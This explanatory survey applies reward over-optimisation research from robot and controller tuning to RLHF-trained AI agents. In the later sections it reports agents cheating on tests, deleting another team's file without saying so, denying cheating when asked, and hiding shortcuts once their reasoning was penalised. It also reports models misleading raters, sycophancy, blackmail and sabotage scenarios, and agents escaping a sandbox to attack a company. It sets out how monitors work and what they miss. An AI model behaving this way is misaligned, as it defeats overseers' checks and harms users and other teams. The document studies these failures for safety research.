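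Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why optimising a learned reward can go wrong. The first is that the learned reward is partly noise, so selecting outputs with high scores also selects outputs whose scores are too high by chance. If true values and noise follow bell curves with equal variance, only half of any apparent advantage is real on average. This shrinks the gains but never turns them into losses. They attribute the fall in true value mainly to the second reason, which is that the reward model has to extrapolate to outputs unlike those in the comparisons.

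### When robots over-optimise

The effect also appears in robots at ordinary levels of search. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer. Its starting policy, which copied demonstrations, already succeeded in all ten runs. At each step, a planner tried 256 random variations of the current plan, scored them with a reward model and averaged them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A single setting controlled how strongly the planner favoured high scores.

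One of the two researchers judged 300 pairs of clips blind, and the resulting reward model predicted 97% of held-out answers. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search but in none of the 20 with hard search. In a recorded hard-search run, it pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. When the same hard search used the true reward, the arm opened the drawer every time and scored higher than the original policy, so the failure came from the reward model.

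The damage came from the 55 of 300 pairs that the researcher had marked "can't tell". Hard search succeeded in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose used the true order for all 300 pairs, but in none when they used it for only the decided pairs. For someone tuning an exoskeleton, walking to compare settings too close to tell apart is mostly wasted effort. A planner needs such close comparisons because most of its choices are between similar plans.

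A check on held-out answers doesn't test this ability. Another reward model for the drawer, trained on 500 artificial answers, predicted 88% of held-out answers, but its scores for the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how badly the search can go wrong. If the planner picks the single best-scoring plan of N, the real gain can fall short of the predicted gain by as much as

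(spread of the reward model's errors over the N plans) × √(N − 1)

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 5 plans scores about 1.2 above average, and the largest possible shortfall is 1, so some gain is certain. The best of 256 scores about 2.8 above average, but the largest possible shortfall is 8. Errors are rarely this unfavourable, but the largest possible shortfall grows much faster with N than the gain in score.

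Searching harder against the learned objective can help or hurt, depending on the task and the number of labels. On a window-opening task it helped with every number of labels tried. On a drawer task it began to help at around 1,200 artificial labels, but on a plate-sliding task even 2,000 were too few. All the tasks were simulated, and most of the figures come from 10 or 20 runs.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found that training with a reward model can increase one type of failure even as the overall success rate rises. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer in an additional 10.9% of runs. Training on the true outcome raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures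 by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% of trials after training with Robometer.

Their explanation matches the three-output example. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it scores far above the usual failure, in which the robot achieves very little. Optimisation therefore turns some of the usual failures into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures, even if successes score just as high as opening the wrong drawer.

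### What reduces the damage

Fresh comparisons of the optimised behaviour have the best support. Christiano and colleagues needed them to avoid the endless rallies. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 answers to compare trajectories the planner had produced, and hard search then opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, up from 11 of 20. When they also averaged five reward models and subtracted a penalty for disagreement between them, it succeeded in all 10. In these tests, a noisy formula stood in for the human rater.

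Repeating the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training on it brings diminishing returns. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) put small language models through four rounds, again with a larger model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, though a small amount remained, and improvements levelled off after about three rounds. The best results came from pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting each round from the original model. Models that had already over-optimised badly were hard to repair by further training.

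Limiting the search is safer but gives up some of its benefit. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own plans by their true returns, measured how often the reward model agreed, and set the strength of the search accordingly. The arm then opened the drawer in all 50 test runs, but with the reward model trained on human answers, the method achieved this by not searching. A deployed robot also has no access to true returns. When the person who had trained the reward model ranked the 100 pairs instead, the arm succeeded in only 5 of 10 runs, because the ranking couldn't reveal errors that the model had learned from the same person.

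Luo and colleagues could test for trouble before training by checking whether a type of failure scored higher than the runs it would replace. To fix the problem in their own case, they scored each run on images that software had edited to return every object not named in the instruction to its original place, so opening the wrong drawer earned nothing. This removed the increase in wrong-drawer failures, but it works only if the software can redraw the scene.

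### Why tested settings are less exposed

In a search over three to six settings, the rater usually sees each candidate at work before it can win, a safeguard that these planners lack. If the surrogate overrates some bad settings, the machine has one bad run, the settings lose the comparison, and the surrogate improves where it was wrong. The last column of the best-of-n table shows that adding candidates does no harm when the judge sees the outputs themselves.

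Tuning a controller with a few gains also involves a much smaller search. Picking the best of 50 random candidates corresponds to a d of about 1.7, while the drawer planner considered 256 plans at each of 150 steps, or 38,400 in one episode. This is only a rough comparison, because Gao and colleagues found that d means different things for different optimisers, and methods such as GLISp don't choose their runs at random. A controller with a few gains can also behave in fewer strange ways than a neural network.

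This protection disappears if the engineer installs the surrogate's predicted best settings without running them first. It is weaker if an easily computed proxy first screens thousands of candidates, as in the Darmstadt driving studies, because the rater then sees only the candidates that pass. A final comparison between the proposed settings and the best tested run would catch many of the surrogate's errors, but it would not recover a good driving style that the proxy had already screened out.

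Testing doesn't help against flaws that the rater can't see. Suppose that 2% of settings produce a good-looking trend plot while wearing out a valve. The chance of trying at least one of them is 18% in 10 random runs and 64% in 50, so a longer search makes the problem worse. These odds are the same as in the table because the rater's judgement now has the same flaw as the spurious reward.

A controller can also win a comparison because of a favourable disturbance, and it may then stay the best so far for the rest of the session. Testing it two or three more times before accepting it would usually expose this.

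Finally, the tests cover only the situations in which they were run. A model predictive controller keeps minimising its objective in every new state, even if a person chose the weights by watching real runs. If the car that Zhu tuned were following a lorry that braked, its behaviour would be as much an extrapolation as anything a reward model produces.

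## General AI agents trained on human ratings

A general AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a command line. Someone gives it a task in words, and it acts until it reports that it has finished, which may take a single answer or several thousand actions. Developers also tune agents partly by asking people which behaviour they prefer. GLISp changed three numbers for the reactor, but training an agent changes billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can tell what one of them does by looking at it. Like a robot with a learned objective, the agent then works in situations that no rater has judged.

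### How ratings enter training

Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the scores come from a reward model fitted to people's judgements, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

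In practice, the score combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like them. The weights on these signals affect the resulting behaviour, much as the weights in a controller's objective do. Some signals need no human rater. For example, software can test whether a program works. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics because software can check the results, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

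AI systems now do some of the rating. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that filtered training examples and another that rewrote answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its Claude models should behave. People still make the basic judgements, but they write them down once and a model applies them to thousands of cases.

Just before releasing a new model, OpenAI collects people's preferences again by giving the model to a small group of users. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and how they use the model. An engineer tuning a controller can make a similar final comparison between new settings and the best tested run.

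### Answers that only look right

The robot hand that placed itself between the camera and the object earned good ratings without grasping anything. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect in text in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a programming problem or a question about a long passage was correct. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but did not solve more of the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24% for the questions and 18% for the programs, although nobody had trained the models to mislead. When raters can't fully check an answer, training rewards anything that makes them accept it, not only correctness.

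In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had combined to cause the problem. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

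Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while two new signals both give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If a developer adds one new signal with a quarter of the total weight, the frank answer still scores higher, at 0.88 to 0.75. If the developer adds both, each with a quarter of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.75. A developer who tested each new signal only on its own would miss this reversal.

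The comparisons before release did not reveal the error either, because users who tried the new model liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A final comparison can't reveal a flaw if raters prefer the flawed behaviour during the few minutes they spend on each answer. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to a conversation in which the chatbot fuelled their anger, then regret it a week later.

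### How often agents cheat

The best-measured specification gap in agents that carry out tasks is cheating, also called reward hacking, in which an agent passes a check in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents do this in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

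| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, so training capable agents doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. The rates don't show which part of training made the difference. They also aren't direct evidence about human ratings, since an agent that tampers with an automatic test is fooling a program rather than a person.

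Rates also depend heavily on the tasks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles and audited every run. Without a rule against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. In the other passes, they cheated, for example, by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. One model's pass rate was about five times its honest rate, so anyone comparing models by pass rate could have picked the wrong one.

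Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### What happens when training penalises the evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and they often mention planned shortcuts in it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains why Google does not try to discourage cheating by penalising such passages, using a training run in which a penalty accidentally reached the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and separate from any production model.

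During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The penalty's main effect was to remove a warning, so a rater who read only the reasoning would have seen less talk of hacking and concluded that the problem was shrinking.

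Training directly on a test can do similar damage. Kutasov and colleagues studied scenarios in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging a rival's research. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took the unethical option in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

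However, training on scenarios like those in the test did not improve the results of separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it hides misbehaviour from the test without removing much of it elsewhere. An engineer tuning a controller usually knows which conditions the test runs covered, but nobody has a list of the situations a general agent will meet.

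### Separate scores for help and harm

A single comparison also mixes two questions. If one answer explains how to make a dangerous chemical and the other refuses, a rater has to decide whether "better" means more useful or less harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the questions by asking raters which of two answers was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. Raters also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. They agreed with each other between 66% and 69% of the time on the separate questions, compared with 62% when asked for one overall preference.

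Raters' judgements of helpfulness train an ordinary reward model, R, and their judgements of harm train a cost model, C. For C, the comparisons determine how answers are ranked, and the labels set the zero point. The labels follow the same formula as in the quadruped work, with the sign reversed and a noise level of 1, so an answer with a C of 2 has an 88% chance of an "unsafe" label, and one with a C of −2 has a 12% chance. Because helpfulness and harm have separate scales, a rater can judge one answer both more useful and more dangerous than another without contradicting herself.

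Training then looks for the highest average R while keeping the average C at or below a limit, such as zero. To do so, it maximises

average R − λ × average C

and raises λ whenever the average cost is above the limit. Suppose a blunt answer has an R of 3 and a C of 1, and a careful one has an R of 2 and a C of −1. With λ at 0, the blunt answer wins by 3 to 2. Once λ is above 0.5, the careful one wins. Unlike C-GLISp's penalty, λ grows when harm appears. After three rounds on a small language model, the share of harmful answers to the researchers' test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%.

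But the limit applies only to the average. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, so the model meets the limit although the tenth answer is almost certainly harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). Their method penalises violations prompt by prompt, so extra caution about cake recipes can't offset a harmful answer about explosives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues add a final test that a model passes only if a cautious upper estimate of its average cost is within the limit.

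All three methods improve on a single preference, but they depend on a cost model shaped by people's judgements. If raters don't recognise a harm, the cost model will give it a low cost and the constraint won't prevent it. The methods also constrain only the training objective, so they don't check the trained model's answers once it is in use.

### What could take the place of the safety filter

The quadruped's filter checked every command against a written function h, however the rater had tuned the robot. Engineers can write a similar function for some of the harms an AI agent can do. If h is the money left in a project's budget, they can borrow the tunable filter's rule and require every purchase to leave at least 90% of what remains. An agent that started with €1,000 and always spent the maximum would spend €100, then €90, and still have about €349 after ten purchases. The payment software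 would enforce the rule however the agent had been trained. Limits on which files the agent can change or which computers it can contact work the same way.

Such a rule still misses cases that its writer didn't anticipate. In Gray Swan's example, the agent was presumably allowed to delete files from the shared store, since that was its task. A rule limiting deletion to its own team's files would have saved the other team's build, but someone would have had to think of it. Enforcement can also fail. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of an environment without internet access and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

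Fraud, manipulation and bad advice have no formula that a filter could enforce. The easiest substitute is a written instruction. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed puzzles by cheating, four cheated more with an instruction than without one, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. A model can disobey an instruction, whereas the filter on a robot stops unsafe commands before they reach the motors.

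A monitor comes closer. It is a second model that reads each proposed action and stops those that look harmful, with a person deciding doubtful cases. Developers could set its threshold from examples that people had stopped, as Feldman and colleagues did for robots, but the guarantee would again cover only harms those people recognised and actions like the ones they had seen. False alarms are the practical difficulty. If the monitor wrongly stops 0.5% of the 2,000 actions in a run, someone has to review ten harmless actions, and will probably start approving stopped actions without much thought.

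*Documented AI Agent Incidents* counts 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, including five where the agent's steps could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. Routine monitoring could have caught every case, because none of the agents took effective steps to switch off a monitor or erase the logs. However, catching an action in the logs is easier than stopping it in time, and a deleted file may be impossible to recover.

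A rejection also has to change what is tried next. In CrashPBO, a crash report lowers the surrogate's estimates near the crash, so the search moves away. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a weaker kind of rejection, a label that other agents could read. Agents working in teams saw a shared record of earlier submissions, some of which were cheats. Nearly all of them copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The label did not retrain the agents, and the record still showed how the cheat worked. Removing rejected cheats from the record would probably reduce cheating more than labelling them.

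### How reliable the raters are

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report that the people who produced their training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If one answer in each pair was better and people's errors were independent, each person picked the better answer about 84% of the time. That is rather good compared with many exoskeleton wearers. But the agreement rate doesn't measure errors that raters share. They may all prefer the answer that sounds confident, for example, which would raise the agreement rate.

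An overall rate also doesn't show any decline during a working day. Text raters' attention can lapse, so repeating some early pairs at the end of a shift would be as useful here as with exoskeletons. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the models misled people who had up to ten minutes for each answer, so giving raters more time doesn't necessarily prevent errors.

AI raters don't get tired, and they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023) that GPT-4 matched human choices between two answers 85% of the time when neither called a tie, while people matched each other 81% of the time. But when they swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. That model is out of date, but developers can run the same check on newer ones.

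Recent evidence on AI judgement is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues produced one set of training examples by having a model rewrite its answers to fit the constitution. This step reduced the trained model's misbehaviour rate from 19% to about 1%. A preference model trained on ratings was much less useful. Training on the examples of good behaviour it selected worked even worse than training on those selected by an AI judge following instructions. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was badly calibrated for such scenarios.

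METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked models to score philosophical arguments in 2026, and Newsroom America reports that the models did worse than people. An AI rater can also have the faults it is supposed to find. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four failures observed in leading models, including mislabelling, sabotaging code and assisting fraud. If the rater and the agent come from the same family of models, they may well share blind spots, as people do.

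### Comparing two runs of 27 hours

Agents now take on tasks that are far too long to judge at a glance. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the best public models complete half of tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that errors in the human completion times could shift METR's estimates by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate is much more robust, so even if today's figure is too high, agents will soon reach it.

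If a rater can check such a run in a tenth of the time a person would have taken to do the work, comparing two runs takes 5.4 hours. Zhu's 49 comparisons for the reactor would then take more than six working weeks, and the 700 that Christiano and colleagues used for each simulated robot would take about two years. Many comparisons would also be of little use. If each run succeeds half the time and the outcomes are independent, both runs fail in a quarter of pairs, and the rater can only say which failure she prefers.

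METR's tasks have answers that software can check, so they don't need a rater. Comparisons matter for work that has no such check, such as a research plan or a redesign of a company's database. To compare two attempts fairly, a rater would need:

- both finished products, and enough expertise and time to try them out
- a record of what each agent changed along the way, including things nobody asked it to touch
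- several attempts by each version of the agent, because a single run may have gone well through luck

Process feedback, in which people rate single steps, is one way to reduce the work. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared it with rating only the final answer to mathematics problems. The study collected about 800,000 labels for individual steps. A reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers.

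The advantage of rating steps may be smaller for agents. A rater can usually tell whether a line of algebra follows from the one before, but whether deleting a folder is sensible or disastrous may depend on what the agent does an hour later. Rating steps could also discourage good approaches that the rater doesn't recognise. Google's accident is a reason to rate only what the agent does. Developers who want to use the agent's written reasoning to detect cheating should keep it out of the reward.

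Summaries save more time, but their reliability depends on who writes them. If an agent leaves a damaging action out of its closing report, the rater can't penalise it, just as she can't penalise valve wear that a trend plot doesn't show. Training on her ratings would then favour agents that write reassuring reports. A summary from a separate model that reads the full log is safer. Even then, the rater should check the log at a few randomly chosen points to estimate how often the summaries leave something out.

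Assisted evaluation seems the most practical option, because people can focus on what a model has flagged as suspicious. The monitor in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reads an agent's reasoning and actions, and labels both single actions and whole runs. The institute tested the monitor on cheating that people had found by hand, but still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, used a similar tool and had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. This check removes false alarms but can't recover cases the tool missed.

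To estimate how many cheats a monitor misses, researchers need runs in which they already know whether the agent cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable ways to cheat into coding tasks, so that software can record whenever an agent uses one. Efroni takes this approach because human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 such cases, its miss rate is probably around 10%, but with so few cases it could be anywhere from 1% to 32%. The planted cheats may also be easier to spot than the ones an agent finds for itself.

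These methods are better at detecting rule-breaking than poor judgement. A monitor can spot that an agent read the answer file much more easily than it can detect that a research plan addresses the wrong question. When METR's staff asked models to design some evaluations, they found none of the evaluations useful. For now, a developer who wants to train on the quality of such work needs experts who can spend hours assessing it, or has to judge shorter pieces and hope that the whole is good if the pieces are.

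### How much carries over from controllers

Work on controllers is relevant to language agents because their reward models use the same logistic formula as those for the simulated robots, and so have the same weaknesses. A comparison can't show whether either option was acceptable, and optimising a fitted score too hard exploits its errors. A separate label for harm helped the language model in *Safe RLHF* for the same reason it helps a quadruped.

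Some practical lessons also apply to controller tuning. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI committed to blocking a release because of testers' doubts even when the measurements look good. The equivalent in controller tuning is letting an expert declare a run unacceptable regardless of the comparison results. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also notes that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. The exoskeleton trial had the same difficulty with six people. Letting each user adjust the tone within fixed limits resembles letting each passenger choose a following distance above a safe minimum.

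However, the most encouraging results with controllers depend on conditions that don't hold for agents. A few dozen comparisons were enough because there were only a few settings and the test runs resembled the later use. Kutasov and colleagues describe a mismatch between training and use in Claude 4, where nearly all the rated data meant to make the model behave well came from conversations without tools. Such data had been sufficient for earlier models that people mostly used for chat, but not for agents that could send emails and run programs. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tasks didn't call for tools.

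An agent can also take information about the judge into account, whereas a PID controller has the same gains whether or not anyone is watching. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any had seen a teammate do so. After an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. Bad gains on one quadcopter don't spread to the next one in this way. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent's test runs are a fair sample of its later work. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own automated alignment tests, which it calls only proxies for misalignment in the real world.

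It helps that developers can give agents reasons, which they can't do with controllers. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas. The model had no tools and never faced the dilemmas itself. Training on this small set reduced misbehaviour in the blackmail and sabotage scenarios as much as training on a set 28 times larger that imitated those scenarios, and it led to better results on a broader automated assessment. Explanations wouldn't improve a coolant controller, so experiments on controllers can't show how well this approach will work.
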